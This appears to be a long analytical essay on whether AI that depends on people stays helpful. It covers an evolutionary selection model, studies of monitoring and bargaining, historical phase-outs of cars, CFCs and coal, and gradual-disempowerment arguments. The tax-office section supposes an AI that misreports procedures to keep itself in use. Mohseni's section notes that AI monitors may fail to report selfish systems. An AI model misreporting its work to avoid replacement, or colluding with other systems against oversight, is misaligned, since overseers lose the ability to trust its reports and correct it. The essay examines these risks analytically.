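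Suppose one company's AI spends part of what it earns on public health. A healthier population then builds, buys and repairs more AI, including the AI of competitors who paid nothing. The competitors' AI grows faster, and after enough generations the helpful AI is a tiny share of the total, even though all of it still needs people.

### Insurance against a shared failure

In the model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances of the same lineage inherit the same pattern of behaviour. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It lasts three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

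An instance can put everything it earns into making more instances, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or it can give up a fraction c of its earnings to help people, for example by maintaining infrastructure. Each lineage passes on the share of its instances that help.

In each generation, a shock hits the whole lineage at once with probability p, such as a fault in the weights that all its instances share. People restore a helpful instance with probability s, called their targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. When s is 0.5, they ignore how the AI has behaved, and when s is 1, they restore only helpful instances.

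Helping is therefore a kind of insurance, and insurance is valuable when growth compounds. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) gives the example of animals that nest either in a valley, where rain drowns their young, or on a plateau, where the sun kills them. If it is sunny 75% of the time, the valley is the better choice for any one animal. But a type that always nests in the valley dies out the first time it rains. The type that grows fastest in the long run nests there 75% of the time.

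The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose self-directed instances double in each normal generation, and helping people costs an instance 20% of its earnings. Suppose also that after a shock, people restore each helpful instance but no others. Over ten generations with one shock, a lineage in which every instance helps grows 69-fold, and one in which half of them help grows 99-fold. A lineage in which none help would grow 512-fold in the nine normal generations, but the shock wipes it out.

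### What selection favours

Lo and Zhao's main theorem covers three cases. If people restore AI without regard to its behaviour, selection favours no helping at all. If they also reward helpful AI in normal times, and the extra reward covers the cost of helping, selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps. If targeting is better than chance but the rewards don't cover the cost, selection can favour a mixture. With no normal-time rewards, the favoured share of helpful instances is

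f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Here r = 2s − 1, which is how much likelier people are to restore a helpful instance than a self-directed one. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the AI's own power to recover from a shock with what people supply.

The term p/c is the value of helping as a hedge, and it rises when shocks are common or helping takes few resources. The formula then subtracts leakage, (1 − p)(1 − s)/r, because self-directed instances that people restore by mistake get the insurance without helping people. It also subtracts substitution, (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r, because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of insurance from people.

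Suppose a shock hits one generation in ten (p = 0.1), helping people costs an instance 20% of its earnings (c = 0.2), and people get nine out of ten decisions right (s = 0.9). The hedge is then worth 0.5 and leakage takes away 0.11, so if the AI can't restore itself, selection favours a lineage in which 39% of instances help. That lineage spends about 8% of its total earnings on people.

If the AI's own power to recover is a fifth of what people supply, the favoured share drops to 16%. The share reaches zero when that ratio is about 0.34, so helping can disappear while people still provide most of the restoration. At a ratio of 0.56 or higher, even perfect targeting couldn't sustain any helping.

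Poor targeting has the same effect. With no self-restoration, the favoured share is zero if s is below about 0.74. If people got seven decisions out of ten right, which is much better than chance, selection would still favour AI that ignored their interests.

Rewards in normal times have a much larger effect because they come in every generation. If B is the reward as a fraction of normal growth, the hedge term becomes p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB). In the worked case without self-restoration, a reward of 5% raises the favoured share from 39% to 52%, and a reward of about 14% raises it to 100%.

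This is encouraging, since customers pay for AI every month and total failures are rare. But it holds only if customers reward what is good for people, and the user ratings Sharma and colleagues studied suggest they may not. If such ratings determined which AI grew, s could be below 0.5, a case Lo and Zhao exclude.

### How AI could outgrow the need for help

Selection can stop favoring lineages that help people, even if people treat them the same way. This can happen when a lineage can invest in its own repairs. In the worked case, an instance spends 20% of its earnings on helping, which increases the restoration it can expect by 80% of what people supply. If spending the same 20% on backups would increase it by more than that, selection switches abruptly and completely from helping to backups. If a lineage can instead recover without spending anything, helping declines gradually as that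 ability grows.

AI can also become too numerous for people to restore. Suppose a fixed number of engineers repair instances one at a time. As the AI population grows, each instance gets less help from them on average, so h_A/h_H rises even if the AI gets no better at repairing itself. If the ratio starts at 0.2, a 72% increase in the AI population raises it past 0.34, and the favoured share of helpers falls from 16% to zero.

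This kind of dilution depends on repairs being scarce. But engineers who fix a fault in shared weights can send the same patch to every instance, as Lo and Zhao assume elsewhere in their paper. By contrast, two instances can't use the same chips or electricity at the same time.

### Who pays for careful targeting?

Somebody has to find out which AI systems help people and direct support to those systems. This work takes time and money, while the benefits of better AI may reach everyone. Economists call this kind of work a public good, and people tend to supply too little of it because they can benefit without contributing.

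Suppose careful people make the right decision 90% of the time and everybody else restores AI at random. With the same p and c and no self-restoration, at least 59% of people must be careful for selection to favour any helping. Below that level, one more careful person makes the extra effort without changing whether selection favours helping.

Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited human trait. If its benefits are entirely shared, careful people have fewer descendants than careless ones and eventually disappear, and helpful AI disappears with them. If careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, carefulness can spread, but usually only if they start as a large enough share of the population.

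Inheritance is a strange way to model a choice that a person, firm or government could reverse next week, but the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance. A company choosing between two AI suppliers has little reason to pay for a thorough investigation if other companies would be the main beneficiaries. Governments often deal with such problems by funding inspections with taxes, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change their result.

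Plants of the pea and bean family face a similar problem. They feed bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria give them nitrogen in return. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* explains why biologists expected this partnership to decay unless the plants could punish bacteria that took food without supplying nitrogen. The bacteria can divide within hours, while the plants take months or years to reproduce, so cheats are much more likely to arise among the bacteria. AI generations are also much shorter than human ones.

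Punishment must also respond even to small differences between partners if slightly worse ones can gain by doing less, as Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* A plant has a private reason to be strict, because cutting off useless bacteria saves its own resources, but people who check AI for everybody's benefit may not have such a reason.

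People also need to be able to manage without AI when it fails. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao calculate that selection preserves this ability in a share of people equal to the chance of a failure in each human generation divided by the fraction of normal growth lost by staying independent. If staying independent reduces growth by 30% and the chance of failure is 10%, a third of people stay independent. If AI becomes more reliable and the chance falls to 3%, only a tenth do, so fewer people can restrict AI that behaves badly. When people judge AI imperfectly, very harsh restrictions can also favour systems that only appear helpful or that avoid control.

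### When some help is too little

The share of helpers that makes a lineage grow fastest may be too small to keep the human population from shrinking. In the model, human growth is

human growth = γ + Λ[f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋]

where γ is growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit from helpful instances and β₋ is the harm from self-directed ones. Λ is AI's influence, which increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI's influence has no upper limit, people need a helpful share of at least β₋/(β₊ + β₋), which is half if the benefit and the harm are equally strong. If the influence has a ceiling, somewhat less is enough.

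One set of simulations uses the same p and c as the worked case and a required share of 32%. With s = 0.9, the favoured share falls below 32% once h_A/h_H passes 0.06 and reaches zero at 0.34. Between those two values, selection still favours some help, but less than the required share. If the AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls towards zero.

The result is very different if AI can't recover from a shock without people. As the population declines, people have less capacity to repair AI, so each shock destroys more of it. AI's harmful influence then shrinks and the population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that such an AI can't drive the human population to zero if its influence has an upper limit. This is the best support they find for Butler's hope, but it shows only that humanity would survive. In their simulation, AI grows again once the population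 has recovered.

If AI can recover from shocks without human help, luck may decide the outcome. A growing human population can offer AI more help, which encourages AI to help people, while a shrinking one offers less. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred. In 52% of them, the share of AI that helps people rose above 32% within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing from then on. In one such run, five early shocks held AI back while the human population grew. In a run with only one early shock, AI grew faster and the human population collapsed.

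### How much depends on the assumptions

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI instances pay for their own copies out of what they earn. Lo and Zhao note that they leave out selection by AI companies. In indirect reproduction, companies decide which AI systems to copy, and they often favour a system because customers find it useful, so much helpfulness does not slow growth. The model fits better where helping people means giving up sales, as when a chatbot tells a lonely user to phone a friend.

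The length of a generation also matters. A 10% chance of a shock per year is about 2.6% per quarter. If developers moved from yearly to quarterly training cycles and helping still took 20% of each cycle's earnings, the hedge would be worth 13% instead of 50%.

A lineage can mix helping and not helping only if its instances act independently. Copies of one model share their weights, so they may well all act alike, in which case either all of them help or none do. In the worked case without self-restoration, selection would then favour a lineage in which every instance helped, which is better for people than the 39% that independent instances would give. But this holds only while h_A/h_H is below about 0.024. At 0.2, selection would favour no helping, although independent instances would still give 16%.

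The weakest part of Lo and Zhao's analysis is probably its treatment of human population growth. They assume that self-directed AI harms people and don't derive this from any account of jobs, prices or food. Population is also a poor measure of how well people live, because birth rates are low in many rich countries and a growing population could still have lost all its influence over governments and firms.

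Selection may also be too slow to matter. In some of the simulations, human control ended, and AI populations then typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to approach the favoured share. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is roughly 300 to 1,300 years. Developers would redesign their models hundreds of times in that time, and the redesigns could easily outweigh selection.

No one knows the real values of p, c or s. The researchers drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself. The favoured share was large enough for people in only 2.4% of those combinations. A normal-time reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. Because the ranges are guesses, these percentages aren't probabilities of survival. The worked case makes helping look more valuable than most of the draws do, because it uses a 10% chance of a shock and the ranges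 go no higher than 5%.

### Other views of mutual dependence

Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected artificial life to depend on people only at first. They compared early artificial organisms to cars, which "evolve" when engineers change the blueprints, to the benefit of both people and cars. Later, they thought, the organisms might gain control of their own blueprints and become autonomous, self-modifying tools. Farmer and Belin therefore wanted people to shape artificial life while they still could. They were especially worried about self-reproducing weapons, which people might not be able to dismantle even if everybody agreed to.

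Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful about lasting cooperation, provided that institutions regulate it. His simulation follows four quantities: how well people are doing, how far AI has developed, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict. An index of coexistence reached 0.99 with moderate governance, compared with 0.32 with no governance and 0.35 with too much, which held back useful AI. Of 1,225 combinations of starting levels of AI development and governance, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and the rest to a state in which neither side gained much.

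Chakraborty also proves that, under certain conditions, people and AI settle into the same stable state wherever they start. The simulated cases must fall outside those conditions, since they end in three different ways. In the general equations, society moves towards a higher total score for safety, mutual benefit and similar goals. That result requires governance, but nobody in the equations can gain by leaving it to others, so they can't show whether people would keep it up.

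*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the relationship between people and AI as a bargain. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for people can produce 70% as much without them as with them. It would give them at most 30% of all resources to keep them working. If AI has made resources five times as productive in people's hands, 20% is enough to keep them as well off as before, so both sides can gain. Once the AI can produce 85% as much without people, it would offer them at most 15%, which is too little to keep them as well off as before. Even at 70%, an AI in a strong bargaining position could give people only just enough to keep them working.

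An AI that no longer needs people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing, but doubts that an AI with unlimited goals would leave them the land and energy they use.

His model also supports the emphasis on targeting. If helpful systems leave 20% of their resources to people and monitors catch one selfish system in four, the monitors must take at least 80% of a caught system's resources to stop selfish systems from spreading. He advises against drawing monitors from the same AI population, because fewer monitors would report selfish systems as those systems spread.

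Even an AI that depends heavily on human work may not need any particular group of people. If it can buy the same work from several groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Mohseni argues that only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, can demand more, and that everyone else then depends on how that group treats them.

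## How often have societies given up technologies they depended on?

People can set better terms for AI if they can manage without it. Nobody has tried to remove AI from a whole society, so the evidence has to come from older technologies. The closest precedent is the car. There are more than a billion cars, partly because people have arranged their lives around them.

### How cars made more cars necessary

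In *The 'System' of Automobility* (2004), the sociologist John Urry described the car as part of a system that reproduces and expands itself. Suppose every house in a town is within ten minutes' walk of a grocer. Some families buy cars, a supermarket opens on the edge of town, and the grocer loses customers and closes. A family without a car now has no shop within walking distance and is worse off than before anyone had a car. This gives it a good reason to buy one and shop at the supermarket too.

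This is dependence in the strict sense, and it affects people who never chose to drive. In *Inhabiting the Car* (2002), Urry wrote that the car "coerces people into an intense flexibility". Drivers can travel whenever they like, but they also have to travel, because homes, jobs, shops and relatives have moved further apart. Buses and trains seem worse than they used to, since drivers are used to going door to door without waiting.

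*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) describes a loop in which governments build roads, roads attract drivers, and drivers pay fuel taxes and registration fees that fund more roads. In the United States, the early lobby for road building included makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks. *The political economy of car dependence* (Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues) adds that governments rely on the car industry for jobs, growth and tax revenue, so officials often help it without any lobbying. Loudoun County is in much the same position with its data centres.

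Cars also inherit traits from earlier cars. According to Unruh, the petrol engine seemed the least promising way to power a car in 1885, but petrol was a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, and a petrol car won a well-known race in 1895. Once garages, filling stations and factories were set up for petrol cars, new cars nearly always ran on petrol. All three links of indirect reproduction are therefore easier to find in the history of the car than they have been so far in AI.

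According to Mattioli and colleagues, the world had about 20 motor vehicles per 1,000 people in 1950 and about 143 in 2015. Population nearly tripled in that time, so the number of vehicles rose about twentyfold. These totals don't show how much of the growth came from dependence on cars, because people also got richer, and many would have bought cars even if the local grocer had stayed open.

Cities are a better test, because rich cities differ in how people travel. Hong Kong is wealthy, but few people there own cars because the city is dense and has excellent public transport. Wealth alone doesn't make a city depend on cars. But researchers who surveyed Hong Kong's car owners found that people came to see a car as a necessary part of their lives once they had one.

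Vienna partly reversed its dependence on cars. Between 1993 and 2014, the share of residents' trips made by car fell from 40% to 27%. The city extended its metro, charged for parking in more districts and cut the price of an annual transport pass to €365. The change took two decades even though Vienna had never lost its trams, and the city still had more than one car for every three residents at the end.

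Distance driven per person has also levelled off in several rich countries, but *Overcoming urban car dependence*, from the London School of Economics (LSE), reports that car ownership is still rising in most societies. It adds that national transport policy tends to improve how vehicles are powered rather than the alternatives to driving.

### Four technologies that governments removed

Governments have had more success with technologies that most people never chose and hardly noticed.

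| Technology | Depth of dependence | Main period of removal | Substitute | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals | Most refrigerators and air conditioners | 1987–2010 | Other chemicals | Manufacturers, buyers, and rich countries that helped poorer ones |
| Leaded petrol | Most of the world's cars | 1970s–2021 | Unleaded petrol | Refiners and motorists |
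| Coal power in Britain | About 40% of electricity in 2012 | 2012–2024 | Gas, wind, other renewables and imports | Plant owners, electricity users and, earlier, miners |
| Nuclear power in Germany | About 22% of electricity in 2010 | 2011–2023 | Renewables, coal and imports | Taxpayers, electricity users and people who breathed the coal smoke |

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray, but they also destroyed the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries only to halve their production and use of the main CFCs. Governments tightened it to a full phase-out within a few years, as substitutes became available. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and some expected to profit from selling the replacements. Households could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out. Developing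 countries got more time, and WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes a Multilateral Fund that helps them meet their obligations.

The world has now phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to UNEP's *Scientific assessment ozone layer depletion 2022* (2022), but their replacements have had to be replaced too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains that industry moved from CFCs to HCFCs, which also damage ozone, and then to HFCs, which don't but are powerful greenhouse gases. In July 2026, governments were still completing the phase-out of HCFCs while cutting back HFCs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

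The damage will also outlast the chemicals. The ozone layer over the Antarctic should recover by about 2066, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. New research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that emissions from chemicals still used in manufacturing could delay global recovery by up to a decade.

Lead stopped petrol from igniting unevenly in the engine, which let manufacturers build more powerful cars. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, when it first went on sale and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. In the United States the decisive change came half a century later, partly because most new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins them. Filling stations sold both leaded and unleaded petrol while the older cars wore out, and leaded petrol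 became illegal for American road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

British coal was in decline long before its last twelve years. Coal mining employed more than a million people in 1920. Oil, North Sea gas, cheap imported coal and the defeat of the miners' strike of 1984–85 had ended most of those jobs before climate policy had much effect. When the government announced in 2015 that it would close the remaining coal power stations, Britain was about to close its last deep mine. Few voters still earned their living from coal, so the plan faced little of the opposition that miners would once have mounted.

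Germany gave up nuclear power while its reactors still worked well. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors in 2010, but after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 it shut eight of them almost at once. The last three closed in April 2023. The government paid the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Supporters of the phase-out point out that renewable power has grown by more than nuclear power fell, but the new renewable power could have replaced coal instead.

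Germany's nuclear phase-out is the strongest evidence that a democracy can abandon a major technology when many voters fear it, even if doing so is expensive. It is weaker evidence that a society can give up something it depends on, because Germans kept using electricity as before.

### Why known harm has not been enough

Unruh uses the term "carbon lock-in" for the dependence of whole economies on coal, oil and gas. He argues that technologies and institutions develop together, forming a "techno-institutional complex". In electricity, for example, regulators approve new power stations, larger networks make power cheaper, and people find new uses for it. Demand rises, so regulators approve more power stations. Engineers train in the existing technology, unions protect the jobs it provides, and banks prefer to lend to firms that already make money from it. Anyone who wants to replace fossil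 fuels faces a small number of companies with a lot to lose, while the benefits of a stable climate are spread across billions of people.

Unruh called carbon lock-in persistent but not permanent, since canals gave way to railways, and whale oil to gas and then electric light. In a sequel two years later, Unruh argued that escaping lock-in might require forces from outside the system.

The world still depends on fossil fuels. Seto (2016) put their share of the world's energy at roughly 80%, and it is still close to that. Total energy use has grown since then, so people burn more fossil fuel. The Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists, projected record fossil carbon dioxide emissions of about 38 billion tonnes for 2025.

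Some of this reflects usefulness rather than lock-in. Wind and solar power are now often the cheapest way to generate new electricity, but there is no equally cheap substitute for coal in steelmaking or for kerosene in long flights. Rising demand can also keep an old fuel in use. Suppose a country uses 1,000 units of electricity, 600 of them from coal. It builds wind farms that supply 400 more, but demand also rises by 400. Coal's share falls from 60% to 43%, but the country burns as much coal as before.

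In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) looked for ten-year declines in the use of coal, oil or gas for electricity between 1960 and 2018, in 105 countries and in larger regions. No primary energy source has declined worldwide since the start of the industrial revolution, but they found 245 declines at the national or regional level. In 147 cases, including some recent government pledges, the fall exceeded 5% of the total electricity supply.

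The largest declines were mostly in small electricity systems. Ten of the 11 declines greater than 30% were in countries that generated less than half as much electricity as the Netherlands does. Britain's coal use fell by 30% of supply between 2007 and 2017, which was exceptional for a system of its size. Among the largest economies, only the United States had a decline well above 10%, with coal use falling by 19% of supply between 2008 and 2018. Large systems contain many kinds of power station and many political interests, and a single pressure rarely affects all of them at the same time.

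Many of the fastest declines in larger countries followed the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments wanted to stop relying on imported oil and replaced it with coal, gas or nuclear power. Fear of dependence can therefore be a powerful reason to leave a supplier, but it doesn't necessarily reduce energy use. Europe's plan to build its own AI gigafactories is similarly meant to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers rather than the use of AI.

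### How representative are these cases?

Successful phase-outs and notorious failures, such as fossil fuels, are easy to remember, but they aren't a random sample of the technologies people have depended on. Governments tend to ban things that already have a nearly ready substitute, so a list of bans makes removal look easier than it is. People also forget the technologies that markets replaced without resistance. Cities once relied on natural ice deliveries and gas street lamps, but hardly anybody studies these as cases of escape from dependence.

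If a society gives up a technology, historians may conclude that the society never depended on it very deeply. That reasoning is circular, so a fair test would have to measure the dependence beforehand.

Research on deliberate phase-outs has some of the same bias. *Phase out in sustainability transitions* (Rinscheid et al., 2021) defines a phase-out as a government intervention meant to end a technology, substance, process or practice that people consider harmful. *Phase-out*, by Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, reviewed 870 papers on the subject and found that researchers strongly tend to study well-known cases. About 61% of the papers concerned substances, 31% technologies and only 5% processes. Some discussed phase-outs that no government had yet tried. The oldest, from 1970, describes American power companies retiring coal plants early in favour of nuclear ones, whereas Germany chose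 to retire its nuclear plants before its coal plants.

Vinichenko and colleagues avoid part of this problem by searching every country in their sample for declines, famous or not. But they counted falls in fuel use whatever the cause, and they didn't list every government that tried to cut a fuel and failed, so we can't calculate the success rate of deliberate attempts from their figures.

Trencher, Duygan and colleagues (2025), in *Decline by design*, come closer to an answer by starting with 233 climate policies from ten high-emitting industrial countries. Some policies restrict the old technology directly, such as a ban on coal plants. Others require a substitute, such as a minimum share of renewable power. The researchers found little evidence that direct restrictions work better. Stricter, faster and broader policies were associated with larger cuts in emissions, but the cuts were estimates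 and many of the policies are still in progress.

They left out policies that only encourage an alternative, because people may add it to what they already have. In some places, subsidies for electric cars led households to buy a second car and keep the old one. Similarly, a firm could hire people to handle complaints while sending more work than ever through an AI model.

### Replacing a part and giving up the whole

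In all four reversals, people kept what the technology did for them. Their food stayed cold, their cars still ran and their lights came on. Cars also show how much harder removal gets as the thing being removed gets bigger. Lead is gone from motor fuel, and petrol is starting to go, with electric cars making up more than one in five new cars sold worldwide in 2024. But the number of cars and the distance people travel are still rising.

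Countries have sometimes given up part of what a technology provided, but rarely by choice. Vinichenko and colleagues found that fossil power declined in Russia and Ukraine in the 1990s mainly because people and factories used less electricity after the Soviet economy collapsed.

A single AI model is comparable to lead in petrol because its developer or customers can replace it and keep the service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Changing supplier is harder, but the Pentagon managed it. On this evidence, a government that found one model dangerous could probably get rid of it, provided nobody had published its weights and another model was ready.

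However, the replacement might have the same fault. The HFCs that replaced CFCs lack the chlorine that harms ozone, but they still trap heat. If a government banned one flattering chatbot, the next could flatter people too, because its developer trained it on the same kind of user ratings. Governments dealt with such problems under the Montreal Protocol by repeatedly amending it to cover the next harmful chemical. A rule for AI would likewise have to cover the harmful trait in any model, whoever makes it.

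Giving up AI as a whole would require another way to do its work. People are the obvious substitute, since they did most of this work until recently. In that respect AI should be easier to give up than fossil fuels, because no country could feed its present population using only the energy sources of 1750. But a kettle works equally well on wind power or coal power, whereas customers would notice if an insurance claim took three days instead of three minutes.

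Vienna may therefore be a better model for reducing dependence on AI than any of the bans. The city kept a good alternative to driving running and made driving a little less attractive each year. A government could require banks and hospitals to offer a service staffed by people, and pay for enough of it to keep it a real choice. That would cost money every year, as trams do, and the case for it would look weakest while AI was working well.

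### When AI does the work of removing AI

AI is in some ways easier to remove than these older technologies. A coal plant can run for 40 years and a car for 15, but companies expect to replace AI servers after about six years and often replace models within two. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it from every user on the same day, while leaded petrol had to stay on sale until the old cars wore out.

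Other features of AI make it harder to give up. For example, nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they have been published. Scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer, and most governments accepted its cause, but there is no such agreement about the harms of AI, many of which come mixed with benefits to the same user. Lead also served only one purpose in an engine, whereas a firm may use the same AI model to write its code, answer its customers and plan its budget.

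The main difference between AI and older technologies is that AI can do the work needed to get rid of it. To close Britain's coal plants, engineers had to redesign the grid, civil servants had to write the rules, and accountants had to work out who would pay. They used electricity from coal, but they did the planning themselves. An organisation that has handed its planning, record-keeping and programming to AI may have few people left who can plan how to stop using AI without its help.

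Suppose a tax office uses AI in 2,000 procedures and wants its staff to take them back. For each procedure, somebody has to find out what the AI does, write a method that people can follow and train staff to use it. This takes 200 hours without AI and 50 with it. The office has 50 people who understand the work well enough, and each has 1,600 hours a year. They would need five years without AI and 15 months with it. If half of these experts left before the project started, the job would take ten years without AI.

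So the office would probably use AI to remove AI. This could work very well, because AI is good at reading old code and writing manuals, but it would make a planned withdrawal much easier than a sudden one. If the supplier went bankrupt or a court ordered the system shut off tomorrow, the office would lose both the system and the quickest means of replacing it.

The office would also have to trust the AI's account of its own work. The AI might leave out a step by mistake. If it had learned to keep itself in use, it might also describe a simple procedure as too risky for people to take over. A competitor's model could check the account, but it might make the same mistakes if its developer had trained it similarly.

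Checking a sample takes people much less work than doing everything themselves. If the AI had described one procedure in ten wrongly, a random sample of 50 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the faulty descriptions. Examining all 50 at 200 hours each would take experts 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. The experts would still have to know the job well enough to recognise the fault.

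## Does the gradual disempowerment argument survive the historical evidence?

An office that depends on AI can still decide to stop using it, if someone is willing to pay. Under gradual disempowerment, people would lose the power to make such decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they have no realistic way of getting it back. Both conditions could hold while people were still numerous and rich.

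### The argument in five steps

Kulveit and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, partly because they need people's work, thought, spending and votes.
2. AI can remove much of that need by doing most of the work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition punishes firms, politicians and countries that hold back.
4. When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they become more likely to lose it over the other two.
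5. At some point, people can no longer reverse the process.

The early stages would feel like success. A bank whose AI trades better than people would make money, and its rivals would copy it. Later, a board that overruled its AI would see the share price fall because the AI had the better plan. Officials would no longer understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change it. People might notice only then that the systems are optimized for targets that don't quite match what is good for them.

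Indirect reproduction fits the early part of this story, when AI still depends on people to build and repair its machines. The danger grows as AI becomes less dependent on people, which can happen while people are still becoming more dependent on AI. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection stopped favouring helpful AI while people still did most of the repairs.

AI could multiply through dependence for a century while elected governments kept firm control of it, as they have of electricity. Evidence that AI is spreading this way is therefore not yet evidence of disempowerment.

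### Oil money and democracy

Governments funded by oil come closest to not needing their people's work. A small workforce can produce most of the country's revenue, so these governments have less need to tax people or bargain with taxpayers.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested three reasons. Oil money let governments keep taxes low and buy support, it paid for larger security forces, and it didn't move people into jobs where they learn to organise.

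Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil did, because Saudi Arabia wasn't a democracy before it had oil. They followed individual countries over time, using records going back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its oil and mineral income grew. They found that countries generally didn't, and if anything became more democratic.

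Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect of oil had changed in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Once governments nationalised their oil industries, the money went to the state, and oil-rich countries became less likely than others to turn democratic. This timing fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it suggests that the effect depends on whether the government itself can live on the income.

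Oil seems mostly to have helped existing dictators stay in power. Norway was an established democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is one. But Norway needs its people for almost everything besides oil, so we can't infer from it what would happen to a democracy that needed them for very little.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, applies the comparison directly. It argues that governments that get their revenue from taxing AI instead of wages will lose their incentive to look after citizens. It also claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Both governments have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies for citizens, who have lived fairly comfortably without much say in government. This outcome is closer than poverty to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

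In recent years, individual income and payroll taxes have supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that came from wages. The government is still far from relying on taxes on automated production.

Being needed has never guaranteed influence. Enslaved people grew most of the cotton that made the American South rich but could not vote, and neither can the foreigners who do most of the work in several Gulf states today. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians court them because they turn out at elections. People seem to gain influence when others need them and they are free to refuse, or when they have legal rights that somebody will enforce. AI could weaken the first source of influence and leave the second in place, at least for a time.

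### What happened to horses

The standard economic comparison is between human workers and horses. The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that machines would reduce the role of human workers as they had reduced that of horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that horses had once seemed safe. Between 1840 and 1900, while railways replaced the stagecoach, the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold to more than 21 million.

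The historian Matthew Lowenstein attributes the rise to railways, which took over long journeys but carried so many more people and goods that demand for short trips by horse also grew. Some people had predicted that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses redundant, but for decades they were wrong.

Horses were then also multiplying through dependence, because farmers and hauliers who couldn't manage without them bred more. This growth ended when another machine could do nearly all of a horse's work. Early tractors could pull a plough but were poor at weeding between rows of growing crops. Later designs could do both, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* adds that rubber tyres let farmers use one tractor on widely separated fields. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

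US farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The decline accelerated, from about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year after that. If the earlier trend had continued after 1940, there would have been about 8.6 million in 1958, more than two and a half times the real number. From 1948 on, about 40% of the animals that left farms went to slaughter, mostly for dog and cat food.

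Horses also took up land. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode calculated in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the cropland used to feed American horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. Once tractors could do the work, that land was worth more for other crops. Lowenstein finds this the most worrying part of the story, because people were fond of horses and still didn't set aside the land to keep them. An AI with goals of its own might similarly want the land and energy that people use.

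### How people differ from horses

*You are not a horse* objects that horses basically had one job, while people have many. Demand for human labour would fall to zero only if none of the money anyone spent paid for human work at any stage, from designing the product to cleaning the building where it was made.

Demand for human labor is very unlikely to fall to zero, but demand for horses never did either. In *What would “peak human” look like?*, the economist Brad DeLong explains that horse numbers fell because one more horse was no longer worth its feed and care. If a horse's work brings in $100 a month and its feed and care cost $80, the farmer keeps it. If tractors cut the value of that work to $60, the farmer gets rid of the horse, although its work is still worth something. Wages could likewise fall below what people need to live on while plenty of jobs remained.

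Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Ownership is the weakest of these protections for most people, because wealth is so unequal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population has generally owned little more than 5% of the wealth. If all income came from capital and followed ownership, an average member of that half would receive a tenth of the national average. In an economy ten times as large, that would match today's average income. These people could live well but would have very little influence over what companies did.

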